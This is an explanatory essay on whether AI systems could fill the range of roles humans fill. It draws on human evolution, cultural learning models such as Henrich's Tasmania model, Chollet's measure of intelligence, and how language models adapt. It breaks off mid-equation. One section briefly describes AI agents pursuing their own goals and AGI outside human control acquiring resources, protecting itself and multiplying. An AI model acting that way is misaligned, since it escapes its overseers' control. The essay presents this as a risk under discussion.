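# Transformative AI and the human niche: what AI systems would need to do what humans do across the world

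## The argument from the human niche to transformative AI

Humans live on every continent and do thousands of kinds of work, all with one biological design. The argument from the human niche is that if certain capacities let humans spread so widely, artificial intelligence (AI) systems with the same capacities could spread as widely through human work. Society might then change as much as it did when people took up farming or built the first factories.

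### What the human niche is

*Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* gives ecology's classical definition of a species' niche as the living and non-living conditions under which it can survive and reproduce fast enough to sustain its population. The paper adds that organisms also alter their surroundings to suit themselves, which biologists call niche construction. Humans do this mostly with techniques that earlier generations worked out.

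A niche is a set of conditions, while a range is an area on the map. A grass that tolerates only one climate could still cover half a continent if that climate did, so *Linking geographic distribution and niche through estimation of niche density* warns against inferring a broad niche from a large range. Humans have both a broad niche and a large range. According to *Ecology of a widespread large omnivore, Homo sapiens*, our species is a habitat generalist with the largest distribution of any land mammal. Hallett and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, found that people in Africa began to use more types of habitat about 70,000 years ago, as they moved into forests and deserts that few had lived in before.

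Anthropologists often use "niche" more broadly. In *Evolving Belief, Evolving Minds*, a species' niche includes its social setting as well as its climate and food, so the human niche includes close cooperation, long childhoods, exchange networks and language. In this sense, it covers jobs such as midwife and tax inspector as well as habitats such as deserts. The argument about AI combines the two senses, so the human niche means the range of environments humans can live in and roles they can fill.

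The two halves of that definition set very different tests for a machine. Strictly, to occupy an ecological niche, a system must survive and reproduce there, and AI systems depend on people for their chips and electricity. Doing human work, such as a tax inspector's, is a much easier test to meet.

Two more terms describe where the argument leads. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive work, though definitions differ. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) quotes two definitions. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a machine that can do the cognitive things people typically can. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that affects society about as much as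 the agricultural or industrial revolution did, though some authors use a lower threshold.

### The argument in five premises

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) calls the inference from human dominance to the power of generally intelligent machines "a short step" that is so familiar that people rarely examine it. The full argument has five premises.

1. One human design fills an enormous range of environments and roles.
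2. Identifiable capacities explain that range, among them learning unfamiliar work, building up knowledge over generations, skilled physical action and discovery.
3. Machines can have those capacities.
4. Machines that had them at an acceptable cost could fill the same range.
5. If machines filled that range, the effect on society would be transformative.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, makes an unusually radical version of the argument. In *Foom & Doom 1* he claims that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, with about 100 million repeating units that start from random settings. For readers who doubt this, he argues instead from the brain as a whole, whose design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and notes that not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. With this one design, unmodified,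 humans went on to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has any obvious connection to tasks on the African savannah. *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* adds that a few thousand hominins became 8 billion people who run an economy of some $80 trillion. Byrnes concludes that since human brains and bodies did this without magic, some algorithm, with some machinery to act through, can do the same.

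Byrnes also expects future AI to enter new fields, such as industrial design, without separate research and development for each one. He says economists expect human engineers to do that work, while researchers who focus on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, expect AI systems to do it. Byrnes compares a future AGI to a person operating a new remote-controlled robot. An ordinary person improves within a few hours, so nobody needs to breed a new subspecies of human for the task. He thinks each copy of an AGI would likewise learn its own job, so one design would be enough for the whole economy.

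### Is the human design general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. Their best example is that chess programs easily beat Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the strongest human chess player ever. They argue that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (2021) makes a similar point with ants, which solve problems of living in extreme climates and chemical conditions that humans handle very badly.

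Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these, and that people, with finite memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems and do not notice the rest.

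Goldfeder and colleagues are probably right that humans can do just a sliver of all possible tasks, but the argument from the human niche needs only the range that humans do cover. Chess is better evidence for that range than against it, because an ordinary child can learn the game even though no ancestor survived by playing it. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that people adapt very well within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Rocket design is a harder case for them, because they have to count it as either such a task or an exception.

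### One person or humanity

No individual has the range described in the first premise. Few surgeons can fly an airliner, and a person who grew up alone on an island would invent neither surgery nor aircraft. Klotz puts the age of *Homo sapiens* at roughly 300,000 years, so if Byrnes is right that the brain has stayed the same, people with that brain did not farm for most of that time. The brain's design was necessary, but humans also needed large populations, a great deal of time and a stock of knowledge that each generation handed on. Researchers still dispute how much of the range is due to individual reasoning and how much to learning from others.

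We can compare one AI system with one person, or a population of AI systems with humanity, and the two comparisons can give different results. The first tests whether the system can enter an unfamiliar job and learn it from manuals, colleagues and practice. The second tests whether the systems can together extend knowledge and run institutions for decades without help. Byrnes has the population in mind in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a short FAQ from 2024, where he writes of future algorithms that invent new science from scratch and collaborate on the scale of a civilisation.

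The term "human level" blurs the difference between what one person can do and what many people do together. In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre objects that people differ enormously in what they can do, so the term doesn't set a single standard. A system with expert knowledge of law, physics and a dozen other fields would exceed any individual, but might still be unable to do what a town of ordinary people does in a year.

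For roles that already exist, it seems right to compare an AI system with one person. A new bookkeeper does not have to reinvent double-entry accounts, and neither would a machine, which can start from much of what humanity has written down. It would not have the knowledge that nobody wrote down, which includes a good deal of craft skill. For widening the niche further, as humans did when they moved into the deserts, the right comparison is with humanity. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how AI systems might do this. Many agents could combine into something like a fully automated corporation, and if they were copies of one system, they could share information at very high bandwidth. This is plausible, but the human case proves only that populations of humans can widen the niche.

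### What an existence proof leaves open

Byrnes supports the third premise, that machines can have the relevant capacities, by arguing that brains have them and brains are physical systems. This is strong evidence that such machines are possible, but it does not show how to build them. Byrnes notes that the dozens of theories of the cortex all disagree, and that decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced an algorithm that matches the cortex.

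It doesn't provide a date either. His guess for AGI is "probably 5–25 years", though he admits that nobody really knows. He also guesses that one consumer graphics chip could train a human-level system from scratch. That estimate depends on his opinions about what the brain computes, and a reader can reject the estimate and still fully accept the existence proof.

The proof from human brains also doesn't favor one kind of AI over another. Byrnes believes that LLMs will never reach AGI and that a different type of algorithm will. A commenter on his FAQ expected instead that LLMs would gradually come to look like a new intelligent species if they were given longer working memory, more senses, a robot body and better reasoning.

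A more basic objection is that what brains can do proves nothing about what computers can do. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) rejects the idea of intelligence as a single quantity that could exist in any material. It argues that human intelligence arises from living bodies in societies, while AI systems compute statistics over learned representations, and that it is a category error to speak of one replacing the other. The paper's own analogies weaken it as a reply to the niche argument. It observes that aeroplanes fly without copying birds and that cars replaced many functional roles of horses without copying their physiology. The niche argument is also about functional roles, so a machine that did an accountant's work in a different way would still count.

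### One general design or many specialists

Even if machines can have every capacity on the list, those capacities could be spread across several machines. Goldfeder and colleagues think specialized systems will outperform general ones. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no one learning algorithm is best for every problem, and the finding that training a system on several tasks at once can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for its capacity. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, made its gains with a design and training specific to that task. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it.

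The theorem matters less here than they suggest. It covers all possible problems, and human roles involve only a small, structured subset of these, in which language, physical objects, arithmetic and other people recur. The more relevant evidence, about competition between tasks, suggests that breadth involves tradeoffs, but their own proposal is still for a broad system. The "superhuman adaptable intelligence" of their title could adapt to exceed humans at any human task, and they would measure it by how fast it learns.

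Others expect general ability to come from many narrow systems working together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls this "patchwork AGI". For instance, several agents might produce a financial analysis that none could produce alone, by finding each other through shared protocols and dividing the work. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, argue for such teams partly because no single model leads on every benchmark. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) states that, for this to work, a society of specialists would have to cover enough domains, settle conflicts among its members and pass structured information between them.

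Coordination is currently the weak point. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) uses an economic model to show how a team with complementary skills can outperform every one of its members, but it reports that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. OpenAI researchers say that training many agents together easily results in each of them working alone.

Human societies combine a general design with specialization. A plumber and a surgeon share a design and differ in what they have learned. The argument therefore depends on the cost of producing each additional specialist. Suppose an economy has *N* roles. Let *d* be the cost of engineering a specialist for one role, *D* the cost of developing one general design, and *t* the cost of letting a copy of that design learn one role. Separate specialists cost *N* × *d*, and the general route costs *D* + *N* ×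 *t*. The general route is cheaper once *N* × (*d* − *t*) exceeds *D*. With thousands of roles, that happens easily if learning a job costs much less than engineering a system for it. Running costs could reverse the result, since a specialist may need less computing power for the same work.

In these terms, the three expectations that Byrnes contrasts are disagreements about *d*. If human engineers must build every specialist, *d* stays high and people keep the small or unusual roles, because automating those roles would not recover the cost of building the specialists. If AI systems do the engineering, *d* may fall so far that many specialists together can do almost everything one general design could. The fourth premise can be true in either case.

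### Cost and effect

The words "at an acceptable cost" matter in that premise. *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless* points out that some 7.7 billion general intelligences already exist, in the form of people, and that an employer can use most of them for less than $2 an hour. A machine that did the same things for more money would have little practical use. Byrnes asks his readers to imagine the opposite extreme, millions of copies of an AI with the skill of the best chief executives, at $0.10 an hour each. The existence proof gives no evidence about which extreme the actual cost would be closer to.

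Byrnes treats human history as a precedent for AGI's effect on the economy. As the population grew, people did more work and also created more demand, so growth led to further growth. He expects AGI to do the same without the delay of raising children. One commenter on his essay about economics doubted that AI would add demand, since people buy things for their own sake and it is unclear how a machine would. Byrnes replied that AI systems could spend on ambitious projects, much as Jeff Bezos spends on rockets. This reply works only if, beyond being able to do a job, the systems have projects to pursue and control money.

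Klotz makes a different argument against the value of general intelligence. He notes that horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without it, while humans, after a far shorter time, already face dangers of their own making. But he accepts that humans dominate the planet, and this is the only biological claim the fifth premise relies on, because an effect can be transformative even if it is brief or bad.

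### New labour and new actors

Ability and price may still not determine who holds a position. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* argues that some jobs would remain human even if AI outperformed people at all cognitive and physical labour. Whether that counts against the argument depends on what it means to take over a role, which a distinction in Katja Grace's *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (2026) helps clarify.

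Grace separates two changes that AI brings. The first is a vast new supply of cognitive labour. Until recently, useful thinking has come from human brains, so its supply has been slow to grow. She compares the change to the move from gathering wild plants to growing them. The distribution of thinking could also change, since every person now has one brain's worth and keeps some of it for private use. The second change is the arrival of new actors, which she calls "guys". These are beings with their own goals who act in the world to advance them. People could create such actors quickly and in huge numbers, and the actors' values might be unlike human ones.

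AI can take over a role by supplying the labour or by becoming the actor who holds the role. In the first case, a company's head of purchasing may keep the role, choosing the aims and answering for the result, while software does most of the work, such as comparing bids and drafting contracts. If AI becomes the actor, a system decides what the company needs, bargains with suppliers and pursues some objective from year to year. Ecological language starts to fit here, and AI Frontiers compares AGI outside human control to an invasive species, able to acquire resources, protect itself and multiply.

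The five premises lead most directly to new labour, because they concern what machines could do, and a machine can do a great deal of thinking without any agenda. Grace adds an economic argument for expecting new actors too. An AI that acts for itself is worth more to its owner than tools that a person has to use, and companies are already trying to build such agents. She expects the new labour alone to be revolutionary and thinks it would probably be good, but she worries that much of it will end up under the control of the new actors.

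## How humans came to live and work almost everywhere

Anthropologists have proposed two main abilities to explain how humans came to live almost everywhere, reasoning out solutions to local problems and learning solutions from other people. Archaeologists can't observe either ability in the distant past, but they can date when humans began to live in more kinds of places, and those dates count against some explanations.

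### A wider niche inside Africa

Modern humans left Africa more than once. Fossils record early departures, probably during wet periods when the Sahara and Arabian deserts were easier to cross. But people outside Africa today trace most of their ancestry to a small population that left about 50,000 years ago. In *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, Hallett and colleagues asked why this later dispersal lasted when the earlier ones had not, and tested whether the human niche had widened first.

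The researchers began with 479 layers of human occupation, between 120,000 and 14,000 years old, from archaeological sites across Africa. They used only layers with radiometric dates, which rely on physical or chemical changes such as radioactive decay, and left out any whose age was uncertain by more than 20,000 years. For each layer, they looked up the simulated climate at that place and time. The analysis used five measures: leaf cover, the temperature range over the year, rainfall in the wettest quarter, and average temperature in the wettest and in the warmest quarter.

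Next they fitted two statistical models that predict where people lived. In the fixed-niche model, each climate measure has the same effect on the chance of finding people throughout the period, so people move when the climate shifts but the conditions they can live in stay the same. In the changing-niche model, these effects can vary over time, so a dry region might be empty 100,000 years ago and inhabited 60,000 years ago under the same climate.

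Old layers are scarcer than recent ones, partly because fewer survive, and that scarcity could be mistaken for a widening niche. Hallett and colleagues therefore drew 100 random samples, each with a roughly even number of layers through time. In each sample, they picked a new date for every layer from within its margin of error and compared the layer with 200 random African locations at that date. The changing-niche model did better in 91 of the 100 runs, even after a penalty for its extra complexity, and in 95 when they used a different simulation of past climates.

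The models that fitted best show the niche widening from about 70,000 years ago, mostly in West, Central and North Africa. People used forests more and more. Their use of deserts rose in wetter periods and fell in drier ones, but after 70,000 years ago it fell less. The expansion peaked about 50,000 years ago, when the lasting dispersal out of Africa began. A second expansion started about 29,000 years ago and eventually included every African region. The fixed-niche model did not reproduce the growing use of forests and deserts, so changes in climate alone don't explain it.

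The study dates the expansion but cannot identify its cause. Around 70,000 years ago and slightly earlier, people in Africa were burning vegetation on a large scale, storing water and eating a wider range of foods. These habits may have allowed people to live in new habitats, or people may have adopted them after moving there. Hallett and colleagues doubt that one invention or a sudden increase in intelligence caused the expansion, because complex weapons and symbolic objects are older. They suggest that an unstable climate may have favoured flexible people. They warn that a wider niche does not prove a larger population, and that a few cultural groups may have done most of the expanding. The data are sparse in places, with only two dated points for tropical rainforest, so they had to sort all vegetation into forest, savannah or desert.

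Fossils with a broadly modern skull are much older than humans' spread across the world. Mirazón Lahr (2016), in *The shaping of human diversity*, dates two finds from Ethiopia to between 195,000 and 160,000 years ago, though she stresses that they differ from each other and from people today. This gap in time fits the view that the brain's design alone did not produce the human range, but skulls show little about how a brain was wired, so a later genetic change remains possible.

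### The settling of the continents

Mirazón Lahr divides the history of our species into five phases. It originated in Africa between 240,000 and 200,000 years ago. Between 130,000 and 100,000 years ago it spread across Africa and into western Asia, and some people may have reached China by about 80,000 years ago. The major dispersals followed between 70,000 and 50,000 years ago. From 45,000 to 25,000 years ago regional populations diverged, and in the past 15,000 years farmers and other expanding groups replaced many hunter-gatherers.

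*Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans* (Saltré, Chadœuf and colleagues, 2024) estimates routes and arrival times for the northern half of the journey, using radiocarbon dates and more than 27,000 samples of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers.

| Region | Approximate arrival (years ago) |
|---|---|
| Europe, by two routes | 48,000 to 44,000 |
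| Mongolia | 47,000 |
| Japan | 44,000 |
| Beringia, which then joined Siberia to Alaska | 35,000 |
| Pacific coast of North America | 16,000 |
| Patagonia | 14,400 |

These dates are for lasting settlement, and small groups may have entered North America earlier, before the ice sheets reached their greatest extent. Saltré and colleagues left out the southern route towards Australia because radiocarbon dating works only for about the last 50,000 years, and most archaeologists think people reached Australia at least 50,000 years ago. Antarctica had no year-round residents until modern times, and the people who live there now depend on supplies from elsewhere.

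Saltré and colleagues also compared the likely routes with other possible ones. The likely routes were warmer, by up to 3.5 °C in parts of Eurasia, and had less forest on average (37% versus 46%). They tended to follow rivers and the edges between woods and grassland. The team concludes that the environment largely determined the routes across continents, while culture may have mattered more locally. These findings explain people's routes better than they explain how people could live in the places they reached, since even the easiest route to Beringia crossed Siberia during the last ice age.

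A species that lives in such different places would normally count as a generalist, but an Arctic seal hunter's skills would not have fed a family in the Congo forest. The archaeologists Patrick Roberts and Brian Stewart therefore call humans a "generalist specialist". *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* (Rodríguez Arce and Winkelman, 2021) summarises the idea as our species using many environments and also specialising in some of the most extreme ones. Hallett's results fit the generalist half of this hypothesis, but they do not test how far any one group specialised. If the hypothesis is right, different groups specialise in different habitats, much as different people specialise in different jobs.

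### Reasoning and learning from others

The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987 that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", and the psychologist Steven Pinker defended the idea in 2010. Plants and animals protect themselves with poisons, shells and speed, and they take many generations to evolve a new defence. A person who understands how a trap or a fire works can get past the existing defences within a lifetime. On this hypothesis, humans live in more environments than other animals mainly because they can think through the problems each one poses. Tooby and Leda Cosmides later called this ability "improvisational intelligence".

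Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich replied in 2011 that humans occupy a cultural niche. Richerson and Boyd (2020) argue in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* that even fairly weak individual intelligence, applied by a whole population over generations, can produce techniques that no genius could invent alone. They note that even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of worse versions first. Advocates of the cognitive niche do not deny that people have traditions, so the disagreement is about how much individual intelligence and cultural learning each contribute.

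Bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, is the best example for the cultural side. Long soaking and toasting make it edible. Shorter processing can leave too little cyanide to taste but enough to cause serious harm over the years. A cook who skipped a step would save work, notice nothing wrong, and reasonably conclude that the step was useless. Richerson and Boyd, who take the example from Henrich, argue that such a practice has to survive in spite of individual intelligence. A chemist can now measure the cyanide, but only with instruments and theories that took many generations to develop.

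Another argument comes from European explorers who starved where local people lived well. Sir John Franklin's expedition left Britain in 1845 to look for a sea route through the Arctic, and its ships became trapped in ice near King William Island. Everyone on the expedition died, in a region where Inuit had long raised families. The sailors had the same kind of brain as the Inuit and strong reasons to use it, but they did not know how to hunt seals through the ice or make suitable clothes. This case is harder to interpret than the manioc one, because a large crew of sick men is harder to feed than a small band of hunters. But it does show that the sailors' general intelligence could not replace local knowledge in the time they had.

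The way humans grow up fits both hypotheses. Among the Ache, hunter-gatherers in South America, a man's hunting returns peak well after his strength does, and Richerson and Boyd cite similar patterns in 40 societies. Hunting evidently takes years to learn. A large brain uses so much energy that, in most apes, a larger one would slow reproduction until the population risked dying out. Humans escaped this limit because adults share food with mothers and children. The shortest human intervals between births are nearly half those of other apes. Either good reasoning or inherited technique could have provided the extra food. Richerson and Boyd favour technique because so much of what foragers eat depends on tools and social arrangements that each generation learns from the last.

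Humans differ more clearly from other apes in how many people they can learn from. Young chimpanzees learn to find food almost entirely from their mothers. Migliano and Vinicius report in *The origins of human cumulative culture* (2022) that a male chimpanzee may see about 20 other adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer sees more than 300. Hunter-gatherer families move camp every 16 days on average, often to live with people who are not relatives. In the Kalahari, one person may keep up to 15 gift-exchange partners, some of them 100 miles away.

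Migliano and Vinicius think chimpanzees could copy more than they do. They can imitate actions, but rarely get to watch a skilled adult closely, because dominant animals do not tolerate others nearby. More equal relations among human foragers gave learners better access to experts and allowed people to specialise, so no one had to remember everything the group knew.

Contact between groups lets people combine techniques that arose separately. Humans or their relatives controlled fire by about 780,000 years ago, prepared pigments by 315,000 years ago and gathered shellfish by 164,000 years ago. Migliano and Vinicius write that by 100,000 years ago people had combined these in workshops for processing ochre, a mineral pigment. By comparison, no chimpanzee tool or sequence of tools has had more than about five parts.

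### Why each process needs the other

Culture still depends on individuals who can work things out. When a useful idea is new, there are few people to copy it from. Richerson and Boyd accept that individual learning matters most at this stage and that copying takes over as the idea spreads. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* treats most learning as a mixture of the two, and argues that trial and error works best inside arrangements such as apprenticeship.

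A recent simulation shows why the two abilities might evolve together. Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, modelled foragers who had to learn which mushrooms were safe to eat. Each species of mushroom had between two and six visible features, and the foragers differed in how many they could notice. In a population of 100 foragers who learned alone, he compared the lifespan of a newcomer who learned from others with that of a newcomer who also learned alone. Learning from others helped most when everyone could notice a moderate number of features. It helped less when the foragers noticed almost nothing, because their neighbours had nothing worth copying, or when they noticed everything, because they could manage without their neighbours.

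The simulated foragers are far simpler than people, and their techniques don't build up over generations. But the simulation weakens the case for a simple reading of the cultural niche hypothesis in which good copying makes up for poor thinking, because a population of weak reasoners would mostly copy one another's mistakes.

Copying is also known to work less well when conditions change quickly, because old advice goes out of date. In *Social learning and memory*, Ammar, Fogarty and Kandler (2023) found that this matters much less if the simulated learners can remember and forget. A group that keeps a stock of past solutions can reuse one when old conditions return, and in their model such groups adapted rapidly however fast the environment changed. This could have been very useful to people who lived through alternating wet and dry periods in Africa.

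### How many people a skill needs

If people get most of their techniques from others, then the number of people they can learn from may limit how difficult those techniques can be. Henrich (2004) modeled this mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Suppose each of *N* learners tries to copy the best maker of fishing nets. The typical learner ends up worse than the net-maker by an amount *α*, but the results vary with a spread *β*, so a lucky mistake or a good experiment occasionally produces someone better. The next generation then copies the best of these learners.

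Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. With this curve, the best of *N* results exceeds the most common result by *β*(0.577 + ln *N*) on average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The next generation starts from that best result and loses *α* in copying it. From one generation to the next, average skill therefore changes by

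Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

When Δ*z* is positive the skill improves, and when it is negative people gradually lose it. Setting Δ*z* to zero gives the number of learners needed to hold the skill steady:

*N*\* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

The ratio *α*/*β* measures how hard a skill is to pass on. A population needs about 83 learners to keep a skill with a ratio of 5, and about 1,670 to keep one with a ratio of 8. Each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7, so a somewhat harder skill can require a much larger population.

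If *β* is 1 and a hard skill has *α* = 8, average skill rises by about 0.9 per generation with 4,000 learners but falls by about 0.5 with 1,000. An easier skill with *α* = 5 still improves by about 2.5 per generation with 1,000 learners. A shrinking population can therefore lose its most difficult techniques while it gets better at simple ones.

Variation helps in this model, because *β* multiplies a positive number. People who make different mistakes give the next generation more to choose from, as long as learners can recognise the best result. Henrich shows that if some children copy their parents, change slows but the threshold stays the same.

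### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich designed the model to explain a puzzle about Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich writes that when Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century, Aboriginal Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, with no bone tools, nets, spear-throwers or fitted winter clothes. Tasmanians had made some of these earlier. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none after about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools became finer over the same period, as expected under the model for an easier skill.

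Henrich leaves out children, allows for a division of labour between men and women, and calculates that the estimated 4,000 inhabitants included 800 to 1,000 learners for a typical skill. By his formula, a group of that size could keep skills with a ratio of up to about 7.4. Nobody has measured the ratio for making bone tools or winter clothes, so the model shows only that isolation could have caused the losses.

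Other archaeologists have suggested that Tasmanians gave up these techniques because they were no longer worth the effort. One proposed that grease on the skin protected people from the cold better than clothing. In response, Henrich points to the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived from similar animals in a similar or harsher climate. They used nets, barbed spears, sewn bark canoes and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps and seven tools to make. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. This is good evidence against the climate explanation, but with only two cases, we cannot separate the effect of population size from the effects of other differences between the islands.

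Critics reject both the history and the model. In *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology* (2016), Collard, Vaesen and colleagues dispute Henrich's claim that mainland Aboriginal groups had hundreds more tools than the Tasmanians. No mainland group whose tools researchers have counted had hundreds of them. Collard and colleagues also reviewed studies of many hunter-gatherer societies and found that the environment predicts the complexity of their technology better than population size does. The evidence for an effect of population size comes from people who produce their own food.

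Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In small societies, children learn largely from their parents. When simulated learners copy only a parent, or whatever most people do, population size has no effect on skill. When they copy at random, it affects skill only within a certain range. Henrich's result about learning from parents does not fully answer this objection, because his threshold holds only if some learners still seek out the best person. Vaesen and colleagues add that a population can make up for lost experts by practising more, or accept a smaller catch because it has fewer people to feed.

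In a later model, published by Powell and colleagues in 2009, separate groups exchanged migrants, and migration had the same effect as a larger population. Powell's team used the model to explain why art and complex tools appeared at different times in different regions. These dates matched their population estimates in Africa and the Levant but not in much of Asia. Collard and colleagues point out that newer estimates produce different mismatches.

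The critics argue convincingly that population size does not predict how complex a foraging society's tools are. Their tests are weaker evidence against Henrich's model itself. His *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, which can include neighbours. Nobody can observe that number in the past, so most tests use total population or density instead, and the model is hard to refute. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* still calls the loss of complex technology in small, isolated groups "the Tasmanian effect", but these criticisms make Tasmania a doubtful example of it. The cultural niche hypothesis does not depend on who is right, because both sides agree that foragers learn their skills from other people. They disagree about how many people that takes.

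### The capacities each hypothesis requires

The hypotheses overlap, and people who settled a new region probably needed most of the capacities below. The last column gives a rough counterpart for AI systems.

| Capacity | Hypothesis that relies on it | Counterpart for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Working out cause and effect in unfamiliar conditions | Cognitive niche | Solving problems unlike those in training |
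| Improvising tools and plans | Cognitive niche | Finding a way to do a job when no ready method exists |
| Cooperating and communicating beyond the family | Both | Working with people and with other AI systems |
| Copying long procedures accurately, including steps with no obvious purpose | Cultural niche | Learning a workplace's methods from those who use them |
| Recognising whose results are worth copying | Cultural niche | Telling good work from bad |
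| Remembering and teaching what works | Cultural niche | Keeping what one system learns and passing it to others |
| Belonging to a large, connected group whose members try different things | Cultural niche, especially Henrich's model | Many systems that share results without all making the same mistakes |
| Mastering one local way of life in depth | Generalist specialist | Copies of one design that each become expert in a different job |

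## Learning unfamiliar work without being redesigned

People can fill so many roles mainly because they can learn work they have never done. A newly hired bookkeeper doesn't know the firm's suppliers or its odd way of coding expenses, but after a few months she does. An AI system might have thousands of skills and still be unable to learn new ones, and its developers would then have to rebuild it for each new job.

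Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish definitions of AGI that describe a system that can already do tasks from those that describe one that can learn to do them. They prefer the second kind, partly because learning is easier to measure. Testing learning requires only measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, whereas testing what it can already do requires more and more benchmarks.

### Learning to drive

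California requires learner drivers under 18 to practise for at least 50 hours with a licensed adult, which is 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Google began its self-driving project, now the company Waymo, in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the general public in 2020. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles with no human driver in 2025, and its engineers have run billions more in simulation.

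These figures exaggerate the difference. Most of the 100 million miles were ordinary taxi service, so the system didn't need all of them as practice. A teenager also starts with about 16 years' experience of seeing, judging distances and guessing what other people will do. And once engineers have built one good driver, they can copy it into every car, while each teenager has to learn from the start. Still, Waymo needed a large engineering team for over a decade, whereas teenagers can learn to drive without anyone redesigning their brains.

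### Chollet's measure of intelligence

A fair comparison has to count what each learner knew at the start. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposes a definition that does this. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. In simplified form:

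*I* ≈ average over tasks of (*S* × *G*) / (*P* + *E*)

- *S* is the skill the system reaches, with more weight for tasks that matter more.
- *G* is the difficulty of generalising, or how far the situations it must handle differ from those it practised on.
- *P* is the prior knowledge about the task that it had before it began.
- *E* is the experience it takes in while learning.

Chollet's full version measures the last three by the lengths of computer programs. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the idea more briefly, as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure they require.

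Suppose three systems play a new game equally well, so that *S* is 10 and *G* is 1 for each. A quick learner with 2 units of prior knowledge needs 3 units of practice and scores 2. A slow learner with the same prior knowledge needs 98 units and scores 0.1. The third system, whose engineers wrote in 98 units of knowledge about the game, needs 2 units of practice and also scores 0.1. Chollet argues that developers can produce skill with enough data or hand-written knowledge, so skill alone is poor evidence that a system could learn something else.

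How well a system appears to learn unfamiliar work depends on the range of tasks used to test it. Chollet compares the human mind to the human body, which evolved for running on the savannah and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but would be useless in Jupiter's atmosphere. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. Chollet therefore measures AI against the tasks that matter to humans.

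*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet himself says other definitions may be valid. A more serious limitation for filling human roles is that his formula leaves out the cost of practice. An employer may not care that a system needs a thousand times as much practice as a person if practice is cheap and every copy benefits from it. Relying on that much practice works for driving, where there are many examples to learn from, but not for the accounts of one small firm, where there are few.

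### How current models adapt

A large language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Before release, developers adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting enormous amounts of text, and then train it further, often on problems whose answers a computer can check. After release the weights normally stay fixed, so the model has to adapt to a particular job without changing them.

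The simplest way to teach a model an unfamiliar task is to put examples in the prompt. A user can paste in a manual and three finished invoices, and the model will usually handle a fourth in the same style. It can do this because it processes everything in its context, the text in front of it at one time, before it answers. Its weights don't change, so it keeps nothing from the conversation afterward, and the user has to provide the manual and invoices again in the next one.

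A long job can exceed the maximum size of a context even within one conversation. The harness, the software around the model, can delete the oldest text or have the model replace it with a summary, which developers call compaction. It can also let the model save notes in files and read them in a later session. People can check these notes, and other copies of the model can use them. But they contain only what the model wrote down, and reading them takes up context again.

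Further training puts new knowledge into the weights, where it takes up no context, but it can damage what is already there. Let *L*₁ be the model's error on an earlier skill and *L*₂ its error on a new one. Each training step moves the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces *L*₂ fastest. If *η* is the size of the step, the earlier error changes by approximately

Δ*L*₁ ≈ −*η* (∇*L*₁ · ∇*L*₂).

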